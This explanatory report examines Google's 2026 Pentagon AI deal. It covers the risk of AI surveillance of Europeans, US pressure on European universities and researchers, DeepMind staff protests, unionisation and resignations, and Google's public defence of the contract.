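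At the same rate, reading and summarising 1,000 messages from each of the 349,823 targets in 2025 would cost about $262,000. Doing the same for ten messages a day from each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents would cost about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. That is a large sum, but a possible one for a department that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

These figures leave out the cost of collecting and storing the messages and running the models on secret networks. They show only that cost would no longer keep an agency from reading messages it already had. For most Europeans, the remaining protection would be the law and the practical difficulty of obtaining their messages in readable form.

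### Permitted, feasible and documented

Mayrhofer's prediction is best supported as a claim about what the contract permits. The reported terms contain no separate protection for people in Europe, and US law allows targeted surveillance of foreigners and some bulk collection. Permission and a low price do not establish whether the government will carry out such surveillance.

The closest documented use involves another company's model. In February 2026, before Google signed its deal, Amodei wrote that the Department of Defense and other national security agencies were already using Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. He did not say whether they analysed intercepted messages, or whose communications they analysed.

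Reuters and Axios reported the terms for Google's models within days of the signing, too early to document much use of the models under those terms. In his farewell note, Mayrhofer cited no instance of the models being used to monitor Europeans. ODNI's annual statistics would not show whether this had happened either, because they include a count of searches about Americans but no corresponding figure for Europeans.

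Evidence could still emerge through a leak or a declassified court opinion. The government often publishes these opinions in redacted form several months after the ruling. Congress could also get evidence by asking the Pentagon, although even a complete answer to Warren's July letter might not cover people in Europe.

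## Has the US government become hostile to European academics?

Since early 2025 the US government has cut research funding, questioned European universities about their partners' beliefs and barred several Europeans who work on online speech, so European academics have good reason to be wary. But these measures have affected particular subjects, critics and institutions, and no public evidence connects them to surveillance by the US military. Mayrhofer based his claim of hostility on a press report about one Belgian university, although stronger evidence was available when he wrote in May 2026.

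### What Ghent University told its staff

Mayrhofer linked to a Politico report about a message Ghent University sent to its staff in spring 2025. Belga News Agency's *UGent warns of possible academic risks in cooperating with US under Trump* reports that the university warned travellers about stricter border controls and the possible consequences of criticising the US government. Researchers who faced questions from US authorities on sensitive matters, such as diversity or climate policy, were to consult the university's North America Platform or its human rights team first. The Brussels Times' *Ghent University warns against collaborating with US under Trump* (2025) adds that they should avoid hasty responses.

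The university also told researchers to keep sensitive data only on its own servers, reportedly because of the risk of censorship or data loss. Ghent believed that the United States was increasingly censoring work on climate change, gender and diversity. If an American partner deleted a climate dataset or lost the money to host it, a copy in Ghent would survive. Local storage might also keep the data out of reach of US agencies, but neither news report gives that as a motive.

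The Brussels Times headline goes further than the guidance. Ghent required staff to check new partnerships against its human rights policy, including its standards on academic freedom and non-discrimination, but did not tell them to stop working with Americans. Neither report mentions US officials turning away a Ghent researcher.

Ghent also endorsed a statement by ALLEA, the European federation of academies of sciences and humanities. According to Erasmus Magazine's *European scientists warn of Trump’s censorship*, ALLEA called the Trump administration's freeze on funding for climate research and gender studies a form of "censorship" and "political oppression". It argued that politicians should not interfere with scientists' language, topics or methods. After Trump's dismissals at the US privacy oversight board, ALLEA also feared that European and American researchers might no longer be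 able to exchange data. That fear is closer to Mayrhofer's, though he was worried about what the US government would do with data on him.

### Questionnaires and lost grants

Ghent had a practical reason to prepare its staff for questions. Höher (2025) reported in *Give us your brilliant, your de-funded, your academics yearning to work* that in March 2025 US authorities were demanding information from European universities about research projects with American funding. One question was whether the universities worked with parties that held "anti-American beliefs". A funder can reasonably ask how a university spends its money, but this question was about political opinions. Höher's short report does not name the universities or agencies involved, so it leaves the scale of the demands unclear.

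The US embassy also sent several Flemish universities a survey about their diversity policies, according to Belga News Agency's *University rectors warn of growing threats to academic freedom*. Both sets of questions were open requests to institutions, which could discuss them, refuse them or tell a journalist. They show that US officials were interested in the politics of European universities, and suggest that the officials did not already have the answers.

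Some European projects lost US funding. The United States abruptly suspended $1.5 million for HIV research at Ghent's university hospital, Belga reported. Four projects at the University of Copenhagen had lost US funding by May 2025, when the administration tried to stop Harvard from enrolling international students, according to University Post's *University of Copenhagen rector condemns Trump’s Harvard crackdown*. These cuts hurt European researchers, but American universities stood to lose far more: the administration planned to freeze $2.3 billion for Harvard alone. The pattern looks more like a campaign against certain kinds of research and university policy, wherever they occur, than hostility to Europeans.

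### Travel warnings and a refusal at the border

Other universities shared Ghent's concern about travel. Erasmus Magazine's *Critics of USA or staff with x as their sex* (2025) reported in May that Erasmus University Rotterdam was warning both groups not to go to the United States. The university lent travellers empty laptops and phones so that border agents could not access confidential information. It also warned that a mistake in a visa application could lead to arrest and deportation. The Dutch foreign ministry, however, kept its travel advice for the United States at green, its lowest level of warning.

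Eindhoven University of Technology put the United States on its list of high-risk destinations, on the same level as Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, according to Cursor's *US added to list of high-risk countries for travel*. It advised staff to borrow a laptop and phone to reduce the risk of espionage. The European Commission told its staff to switch off their phones at the US border and keep them in protective sleeves if they left them unattended, according to a press report quoted in *Device Searches and Security at the Center of New U.S.-Bound Traveler Advice* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that top officials received disposable phones but denied that this was new. ASIS notes that border searches of devices are typically rare.

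In March 2025 US officers turned back a French researcher after searching his phone, the kind of case these institutions feared. David Dreyer Lassen, the rector of the University of Copenhagen, told the University Post that the officers had found messages criticising the Trump administration. But the US Department of Homeland Security denied a political motive and said the man was carrying confidential material from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Lassen said that such treatment was "not the norm" and that most staff should go ahead with their trips, though he suggested that outspoken critics consider taking a clean computer.

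Some academics stayed away from the US without waiting to be refused a visa. Jan Danckaert, the rector of the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels (VUB), said in September 2025 that he no longer expected to qualify for a US visa because he had criticised the state of academic freedom in the country. The Brussels Times' *VUB chancellor pulls out of US trade mission citing visa worries* (2025) reports that he withdrew from a royal trade mission, and that Petra De Sutter, Ghent's new rector, also decided not to go. Danckaert predicted a refusal, so his case is evidence of fear among senior academics, not of a US decision against him.

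### The visa policy on "censorship"

The best evidence of official hostility is a visa policy that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced on 28 May 2025. It allowed the State Department to refuse visas to foreigners it considered "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans, and to their immediate families. US law normally protects foreigners from exclusion over statements that would be lawful in the United States, but the secretary can override that protection if he personally finds a compelling foreign policy interest.

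The policy soon reached people with no official power. In December 2025 the department told consular officers to examine the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The officers were to look for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. These details come from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

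On 5 December the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X about $140 million for breaking EU transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about illegal content. The others were Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who lead organisations that study online hate and disinformation, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who work for HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed was already a permanent US resident. Rubio declared him deportable without notice, and Ahmed needed a court order to prevent his detention.

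Rubio did not target any of the five for university research, but academics in the same field thought the warning applied to them too. Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, told the court that she had begun to censor her writing and speaking and hesitated to travel abroad. The coalition that brought the case has about 500 members in 47 countries. Some of its foreign members in the United States missed its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that officials would not let them back in.

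On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violates the constitutional right to free speech because it penalises people for their viewpoint. In the autumn the parties were still arguing over how to interpret his order, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case page by one of the groups behind the lawsuit. But the policy was fully in force when Mayrhofer wrote his note in May. It would have supported his claim better than Ghent's guidance because it was a formal act of the US government against named Europeans.

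### The dispute over Nathan Cofnas

Three months after Mayrhofer cited Ghent University, the US government threatened its ties with the university over Nathan Cofnas, an American philosopher with a one-year research post there. Cofnas argues that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. In July 2026 he accused Jason Arday, a Black professor at Cambridge, of plagiarism. Arday denied it, resigned in early August and died within days. On 20 August Ghent opened a preliminary disciplinary investigation into Cofnas and suspended him as a precaution, saying it took his public statements about the matter very seriously.

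Bill White, the US ambassador to Belgium, responded on X the next day, condemning what he called retaliation against an American scholar for accurate whistleblowing. He noted that the US government funds research and exchanges at foreign universities, and announced that it was "reviewing any relationships we have with Ghent University". Noovo Info's *Affaire Jason Arday* (2026), which carries an AFP report, dates the statement to Saturday 22 August, but UnHerd's *US condemns Ghent University suspension of Nathan Cofnas* (2026) had already quoted it on Friday evening.

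De Sutter told Belga that she supported academic freedom "100%" and that her critics did not know the case file, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University denies restricting academic freedom in suspending 'race realist' Cofnas* (2026). More than 900 academics signed an open letter that described the proceedings as apparent retaliation, while a rival letter from Ghent academics defended them as a matter of ethical conduct.

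On 26 August the university announced a milder measure. For three months Cofnas would have to work remotely, could not teach and could research only the topics for which Ghent had appointed him. A day later White said that the parties had agreed to lift the suspension and that he looked forward to continuing the relationship with the university. Cofnas thanked him for helping to bring about "a just outcome", according to *Cofnas to remain at Ghent after intervention by US ambassador* (Attenborough, 2026), a report for a British campaign group on academic freedom.

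Ghent University's *Information and updates on the case of a postdoctoral researcher* (2026) confirms that the university had been in contact with White and had told him about the inquiry and the measures, but it does not mention an agreement. The inquiry continued, and in late November Ghent extended the restrictions until the end of February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University extends disciplinary measures against philosopher* (2026). White may have influenced the change from suspension to remote work, as Cofnas believes, but he did not end the case. None of these accounts mentions a grant or exchange that Ghent lost because of his review.

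In a commentary for UnHerd (2026), John Sailer of the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, called such pressure from a foreign government on a university unprecedented. He said Ghent had two small ongoing grants from the US Department of Defense. White's threat shows that a US official was ready within about a day to use research ties as leverage over how a European university treats its own staff. The threat was hostile to the university, but the US government sided with the academic at the centre of the dispute.

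### Washington's reasons and the ties that remain

The administration says it is defending free speech. Trump declared in January 2025 that ending "censorship" was US policy, and Rubio accused the five Europeans of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. Government lawyers told Boasberg that the visa policy was narrow, that removal decisions were made case by case and that the researchers' fears were subjective. He rejected those arguments, partly because officials had themselves described the visa bans and the move to deport Ahmed as a single campaign. White defends Cofnas on the same principle of free expression, but the government applied it selectively, as it was penalising other researchers for their work on online speech.

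Most cooperation between European and American universities has survived. Friederike Schröder, managing director of the German U15, an association of large research universities, told QS Insights that the change was "less a sudden rupture" than a "climate shift", with more caution on the European side, and that institutional and scholarly ties "remain deep". Times Higher Education's *‘Academic diplomacy’ can bridge political divides, says EUA head* (May 2026) reported that university leaders across Europe were increasingly worried about their international research links. Josep Garrell, head of the European University Association, argued that universities should be able to keep working together even when their governments fall out.

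### From hostility to surveillance

The record supports a narrower claim than Mayrhofer's: parts of the US government are hostile to Europeans who criticise it or work on subjects it dislikes. The State Department, its embassy in Belgium, border officers and research funders acted on this hostility. The Department of Defense appears in the record only as a source of grants to Ghent.

An executive order of January 2025 comes closest to connecting the two. In it, Trump told four senior officials to recommend action against foreigners who undermine Americans' constitutional rights, including free speech. One was the director of national intelligence, whose remit includes the Pentagon's NSA. Trump had therefore formally invited intelligence officials to contribute to the campaign that produced the visa policy. But the order asked for recommendations and did not authorise surveillance. Officials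 could read the evidence that the court describes, such as CVs, LinkedIn profiles, letters and published reports, without intercepting anything.

A language model could also screen visa applicants cheaply by searching thousands of CVs for a few suspect job descriptions. But consular officers work for the State Department, so the Pentagon deal would not cover their use of one. The deal could affect visas or grants only if the military collected or analysed information about academics and passed it to the officials who make those decisions. US surveillance law leaves some room for that, but nobody has documented a case involving a European academic. Such work would be secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

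Researchers who study disinformation, hate speech or content moderation are the most exposed, especially if they live in the United States on a visa and can lose their home as well as their access. People who work on climate, gender or diversity risk losing any American grants they have. Outspoken critics run some risk whenever they carry a phone across the border, and transgender and non-binary staff may have trouble with their documents whatever they study.

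US officials have not singled out Mayrhofer's research subjects, phone security and digital identity, and his tenured post in Austria does not depend on a US visa. His resignation may affect his standing with the US government more than his research does. He has been publicly known as a critic of that government since June 2026, and the advice Rotterdam gave its own staff would discourage him from travelling to the US.

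## How did engineers and academics in Europe respond?

Google staff in Europe protested against the Pentagon deal, mostly for reasons other than Mayrhofer's, and much of the protest came before his note. On 5 May, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Staff publicly objected to killing, weak oversight and support for authoritarian governments. A few mentioned surveillance, but none is on record predicting, as Mayrhofer did, that the US government would use Google's AI against Europeans. No organised academic response to him is known.

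### The order of events

Mayrhofer sent his note on 18 May, and few people outside Google could have read it before June, so earlier statements by European engineers and academics cannot be responses to him.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | AI researchers at a Paris conference favour a statement supporting Anthropic, by Alex Turner's account |
| 27 April | Google staff send their open letter, and Google signs the Pentagon deal |
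| 5 May | DeepMind staff in London ask Google to recognise two unions |
| 18 May | Mayrhofer sends his farewell note to colleagues |
| 20 May | Google declines the unions' request but offers talks |
| About 11 June | Business Insider makes Mayrhofer's note widely known |
| October | Kirsch and Liguori resign |
| 1 December | London staff are still waiting to vote on the union |

Even the October resignations had earlier causes. Kirsch had criticised the deal in April, and Liguori had stopped working the day after it became public. Turner, who resigned from DeepMind in the United States, is the only engineer known to have commented on Mayrhofer by name.

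### The union bid at DeepMind

Unions were already organising at Google in Britain before the Pentagon deal. Unite, a large general union, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers, had jointly applied for recognition at Google UK. The Central Arbitration Committee's page on the application, *CAC Outcome* (2025), is dated 21 November 2025. The committee is the public body that can require a British employer to recognise a union. The employer must then negotiate with the union, which represents a defined group of staff, including those who never joined.

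The Pentagon deal added to an existing campaign at DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that much of the campaign's early energy came from anger about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. Middle East Eye reported that staff also objected to American use of the technology in the war on Iran.

On 5 May, eight days after Google signed the deal, the DeepMind workers wrote to management asking it to recognise the CWU and Unite. CWU members at DeepMind had backed the request by 98%, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Only CWU members could vote, but the unions wanted to represent around 1,000 staff linked to the London office.

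The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole wanted. Middle East Eye wrote that "hundreds" of workers had voted, and the union published a percentage without a count. If 300 members had taken part, for example, 98% would be 294 people, or about 29% of the staff the unions hoped to represent. Google's spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff in general, although according to many headlines that week, DeepMind workers had voted to do so.

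The workers made five main demands:

- Google should stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in February 2025.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, a demand Gizmodo found in a list posted by the CWU's technology branch.

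If Google kept the Pentagon as a customer, the second demand would help someone in Mayrhofer's position the most. Because the old pledge covered people of every nationality, the London staff were asking for broader protection than OpenAI or Anthropic had sought. However, they presented it as a return to Google's earlier principles and did not mention a threat to Europeans.

The CWU also told Nolan about plans for in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Such a strike could cost Google more than another petition would, because the company sells Gemini to civilian customers as well as to the Pentagon.

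### Google's answer and the vote to come

The workers' letter gave management ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks. On 20 May, two days after Mayrhofer's note, Google said it had rejected voluntary recognition but would negotiate through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, 2026).

Each side could present Google's offer of talks as progress. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes the Communication Workers Union (CWU) as welcoming the offer. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), a press release issued the same day, calls the talks a historic first. The offer also gave Google time by opening a period of 20 working days, which would have ended in mid-June unless both sides extended it. The unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition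 only if the talks failed.

Under a voluntary recognition agreement, an employer and a union can agree to bargain about anything, including military contracts such as the Pentagon deal. If the committee imposes recognition, the law guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on those three subjects.

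DeepMind now relies on this limit. Two employees told Steinhorn that management first tried to discourage them by claiming that unions were undemocratic. When that failed, the company argued that staff could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they worked on. Google has the stronger case under current law. The unions could win recognition and still have no legal way to make the company discuss the Pentagon deal, let alone end it. They would have to rely on strikes, publicity and the threat of resignations.

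DeepMind's London staff had not voted by 1 December. Steinhorn wrote that the election would come soon and cover about 1,200 employees, more than the estimate in May. The union needs a majority of the votes cast to win. The organisers hope that over half the staff will vote, in which case a little over 300 votes in favour could be enough. The election will be the first measure of the campaign's support among DeepMind employees outside the CWU.

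A new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces has also made recruitment easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including those at King's Cross in London. Since the law had already given unions that right, the agreement does not show that Google had become more sympathetic to them.

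### Andreas Kirsch

Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, criticised the deal under his own name as soon as it became known. He told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the decision to supply AI for classified work, according to the news aggregator AskFuzz. IBTimes UK soon applied the phrase to a wider group, in a headline about DeepMind scientists in revolt.

Mayrhofer did not leave immediately. In the months after the deal, he wrote the essay *Trust is not Governance*. Turner, who had independently reached a similar view, cited it to support his argument that a well-meaning leader with a "seat at the table" cannot replace binding rules. Mayrhofer's work on insider attacks was also based on a reluctance to rely on good intentions.

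Kirsch resigned in October, about six months after his first public criticism. On 24 October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that two researchers' departures had drawn attention to how Google oversees its military work. It added that, according to the BBC, other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Kirsch's April remark was about classified work in general, and he did not base it on any danger to Europeans.

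### Sofia Liguori

Liguori, an Italian research engineer living in London, joined DeepMind in 2023. She considered it "a dream company" and worked on AI for routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. Then she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel, and began to doubt whether she should be there. Biddle (2026) tells her story in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, published in The Intercept.

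The day after the Pentagon deal became public, Liguori stopped working, taking a mix of sick leave and holiday. Around that time she told Bloomberg that management had responded to staff concerns by encouraging people to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad", IBTimes UK reported. She took part in the union campaign before resigning in the week of 21 October. She told Steinhorn she had felt too ashamed to keep working for Google and could no longer find any motivation.

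Liguori's objections went beyond the contract and its protections against surveillance. She feared that DeepMind's military work lacked proper human oversight of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Automated systems can shorten that sequence to seconds, which leaves a person little time to notice a mistake. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and argued that the race to build general-purpose AI would do more harm than good in today's society.

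Liguori, an Italian in Britain, is a non-US person like Mayrhofer, and US law gives her communications the same weak protection. She could have made his argument about herself, but she emphasised the people whom the US or Israeli military might kill and her own part in helping those militaries.

### What staff can say in public

Liguori also published the employment agreement that DeepMind gives its researchers. Its non-disparagement clause forbids them to share negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives. She looked into other leading AI companies and told Steinhorn that none had a clause this restrictive. "Criticism is not disparagement," she said, but a clause that covers any negative opinion barely distinguishes between the two.

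The clause matters most to former employees. They would normally be free of pressures such as pay and promotion, which give current employees reason to be careful, but those who signed this agreement must still weigh the risk of a legal claim. Liguori criticised the company openly despite the clause, and by December DeepMind was reportedly looking at changing existing contracts. Steinhorn attributes this to Liguori's public campaign.

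Most of the other DeepMind employees who spoke to reporters about the union did so anonymously, including the two whom Steinhorn interviewed. Those two admired the "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which deliberately had no leader for opponents to single out, and saw it as a model for their own anonymity. Anonymity protects the staff, but it makes their views harder to weigh because readers cannot tell whether several articles quote different people or the same few organisers.

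### Staff who stayed

The anonymous employees who remained at DeepMind disagreed with Mayrhofer mainly about how to respond to the deal. He had concluded that he could no longer align himself with the company, but they still thought they could change it. One told Nolan they hoped the union would help the leadership "grow a spine" and stand by its stated values. Another wanted staff to have a say in ethics reviews, in decisions about releasing AI systems, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

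The second employee, a researcher, said staff influence had never been "very direct" and had worked by drawing attention to a project until it was more trouble to the company than it was worth. That fits Project Maven, a small contract that Google could give up with little loss. The company now has a much larger defence business to protect, and current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining position.

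Steinhorn's sources were more confident. They said DeepMind's researchers were hard to replace and the company had gone years without layoffs because it worried about losing people. They also saw a reason to hurry, since AI may soon let companies claim they can replace researchers too. Liguori argued companies could not afford a strike by the people who maintain systems such as Gemini, but said one was not close.

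The two assessments are compatible if influence depends on who leaves. Turner guessed that Google would hardly notice losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen to ten people it could not replace. Later events have partly tested this idea. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported in August that the laboratory was restructuring after model delays and a series of prominent departures. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had also left by then. But there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal, and resignations for other reasons put no pressure on Google to end the deal.

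### Did any of them share Mayrhofer's fear?

Among staff in Britain, the concern closest to Mayrhofer's came from a DeepMind worker who gave The Guardian a reason for joining the union. In comments that Gizmodo reprinted, the worker worried about AI being used to strengthen authoritarian rule through "military or surveillance applications, both foreign and domestic". The worker also said that the war in Iran and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggested that the department was "not a responsible partner".

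The word "foreign" makes this similar to Mayrhofer's warning, because most of the American debate was only about domestic surveillance. But the worker, who is in London, could have meant either American surveillance of people abroad or surveillance by any government other than Britain's. The worker did not say that Europeans in particular were at risk.

One of Steinhorn's sources had joined the campaign because AI was helping authoritarian governments, and counted the United States among them. Mayrhofer similarly began his argument by describing the US government as hostile. The organisers also want the right to withdraw from work that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or "conduct surveillance", though most of their public statements have been about war.

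The difference arose because the union needed the votes of hundreds of colleagues, whereas Mayrhofer was explaining a personal decision. The union naturally put first the harm that those colleagues already accepted as real. People in Gaza and Iran were already living through wars when the staff spoke, but nobody had shown that the Pentagon was using Google's AI to monitor Europeans.

### Alex Turner in the United States

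Turner campaigned from inside Google before the deal, starting in January 2026 after federal agents shot dead two people in Minneapolis. At first he wanted the company to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities, but he turned to military AI when the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to resist a deal without limits. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, including a review body that would report to AI staff each year if management overruled it.

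Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who was still DeepMind's chief executive, on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner had not received their assessment when Google signed. He then resigned. Like Liguori, he was mainly concerned about killing, in his case by autonomous weapons. He also objected to what he called mass profiling, meaning the use of AI to infer things from data already collected, such as whether a person dislikes the government.

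Of these engineers, Turner came closest to addressing the gap in the contract that worried Mayrhofer. His petition asked for protection only for Americans, in line with Anthropic's position. He later regretted this as "too small of an ask" and demanded more protection for non-Americans in his proposed contract language.

Turner also praised Mayrhofer in an account of his own resignation, published in the summer. He called Mayrhofer "brave" and wrote that he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. He quoted the line about management's moral compass but did not discuss the argument about Europe.

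### The Paris conference

The closest that academics came to collective action in Europe was two months before Google's deal, and the effort produced no result. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024, met in February at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Its best-known figure is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Turner, who had once worked in Russell's laboratory, attended and later described what happened.

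On 25 February, Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until Friday to accept "all lawful use" of its AI. He asked Russell for a public statement, and Russell agreed to seek one and to consult the association's members. At the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, then asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. He said members would be asked for their opinions and sent non-members to the membership desk, and Turner paid the $75 fee.

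According to Turner, Nitzberg told him the poll would close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of members agreed, Russell would sign for the association; otherwise, he would sign in his own name and invite others to join him. But Turner never received a ballot. Nitzberg said on Thursday that the association would have to act after the deadline, and by Friday Turner understood that it would not act at all. Nitzberg later refunded Turner's fee on request. Over the next two months, Turner wrote to him repeatedly, asking at least for private introductions to people with influence at Google, and got no reply.

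The association's side is known only from Turner's account. He says that Nitzberg's reasons kept changing, and that one of them was that a statement was unnecessary because Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms. Russell had also promised to act only if time allowed. Two days is very little time for an international body to draft a text and poll its members, so the association had a reasonable excuse for missing the deadline. But the short deadline does not excuse its silence in the weeks afterwards, when Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and Google was still negotiating.

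Turner is not a neutral witness, since he had counted heavily on Russell's help. But he gives dates, names and the terms of the vote, which the association could easily correct if they were wrong. He also asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Canada, whose office replied that he would not make a statement and gave no reason. Both Russell and Bengio had signed an international call in September 2025 for binding limits on AI, including bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, but neither made a public statement when one government and one company were in dispute over such limits.

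The episode is only weak evidence of how academics in Europe responded. The conference was in Paris, but the people who could have spoken for it worked mainly in North America, and the proposed statement defended an American company. Nobody in Turner's account raised the surveillance of Europeans.

### Why academics did not organise around Mayrhofer

No statement on Mayrhofer is known from JKU, from an Austrian or international computing society, or from FIfF, a German association of computer scientists that has long opposed military uses of computing. This is weak evidence that academics did not care, because a notice in German on a small society's website is easy to miss and colleagues may have written to him privately. But if there was an organised campaign, it did not become widely known.

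Mayrhofer had not asked for a protest, and the Pentagon deal he objected to did not cancel any grants or stop any research projects. European academies protested in 2025, when the Trump administration froze research funding, because they could point to direct interference with science. A professor protesting the Pentagon deal would have had to base the argument on a danger that nobody could yet document.

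A university cannot normally dismiss a tenured professor such as Mayrhofer for criticising a company. Doctoral students and researchers on two-year contracts lack that protection, and they may hope to work for Google or DeepMind one day. Tenured professors are a small minority in most departments, so few researchers can speak as freely as Mayrhofer.

Tenure protects a professor's job but little else. If a company pays for a laboratory's doctoral students, a professor who quarrels with it puts their jobs at risk. The company can also withdraw support that never appears in a budget, such as internships, early access to software or help from its engineers. Professors can see these risks without the company making a threat.

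The conflict is sharper for academics who also work for a company. They gain inside knowledge and influence, but the company's contract binds them alongside the university's rules. A professor who also worked for DeepMind under the agreement Liguori published could have full academic freedom at the university and still be barred for life from criticising the laboratory. Mayrhofer, who worked for Google's Android team, published his criticism before his notice period had ended. Geoffrey Hinton, who for years combined a university post in Toronto with work at Google, left the company in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering Google's interests.

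University rules on military research offer academics little help in this case. Many German universities have a "civil clause", a commitment to do research only for peaceful purposes. Such a clause can stop a university laboratory from taking on a weapons project, but it does not normally cover what a company does with its own products, even if one of the university's professors works there part-time. Mayrhofer's research on phone security and digital identity would have complied with such a clause both before and after Google signed the Pentagon deal.

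Ghent University checks new partnerships against its human rights policy. A university with a similar rule could ask Google how the military uses the company's AI before agreeing to a joint project. Google could not give a full answer about classified work, so the university would have to decide whether to accept the uncertainty. It might also have to explain any Pentagon grants of its own, as Ghent would.

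## What do Google and supporters of the deal answer?

Google answers that democratic governments need good AI and that it weighs the risks of military work before taking it on. This answers concerns about weapons or effects on Americans better than it answers Mayrhofer's. Google is not known to have promised anything specific about the surveillance of people outside the United States under the deal.

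### Kent Walker's memo

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, defended military work in a memo to staff on 28 April, the day after Google signed the deal. He wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", and that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reports that he also listed earlier classified work on cyber security, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare.

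Walker's examples show that secret work can be harmless. But each had a known purpose, whereas the lawful-purpose clause leaves the purpose open. Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, pointed out that Walker did not explain how anyone would check compliance on a secret network.

Walker also promised that Google would handle military work much as "other major AI labs" do. There is a serious business argument for this. Nolan reported that Google could cite legal and commercial risks if it refused terms that OpenAI and xAI had accepted. Google had a large Pentagon cloud business at risk, and the Pentagon had already ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal appeals court upheld one version of Anthropic's supply-chain designation in September.

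Critics reply that Google could have asked for more. After protests by staff and customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and renegotiated parts of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Human Rights Watch (2025) had warned of "a race to the bottom" when Google cited global competition in dropping its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Walker also left Anthropic, in which Google was investing up to $40 billion, out of the comparison.

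Walker also argued that governments can already use open-source AI for national security. About three weeks earlier, Google had released Gemma 4, a model that anyone may download and run, so the Pentagon could have put a Google model on a secret network without asking the company. This is a good reply to the claim that a refusal would have kept capable AI away from the military. But the Pentagon did not need Gemini if open models were good enough, and if Gemini is better, Google shares responsibility for what the improvement makes possible. Mayrhofer's objection applies either way, because it was about working for the supplier.

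### A commitment about domestic surveillance

Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told The New York Times that the company remained committed to keeping AI out of "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). Walker's memo and the reported contract contain the same limit and also use the word "domestic".

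Google's general principles are broader. In the text that replaced its old pledges in 2025, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), the company promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A European could reasonably appeal to that, since privacy is a human right under a United Nations treaty that the United States has ratified. However, the US government has long held that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory. Google has not said publicly whether it agrees, or whether it would consider bulk monitoring of foreigners a breach of its principles.

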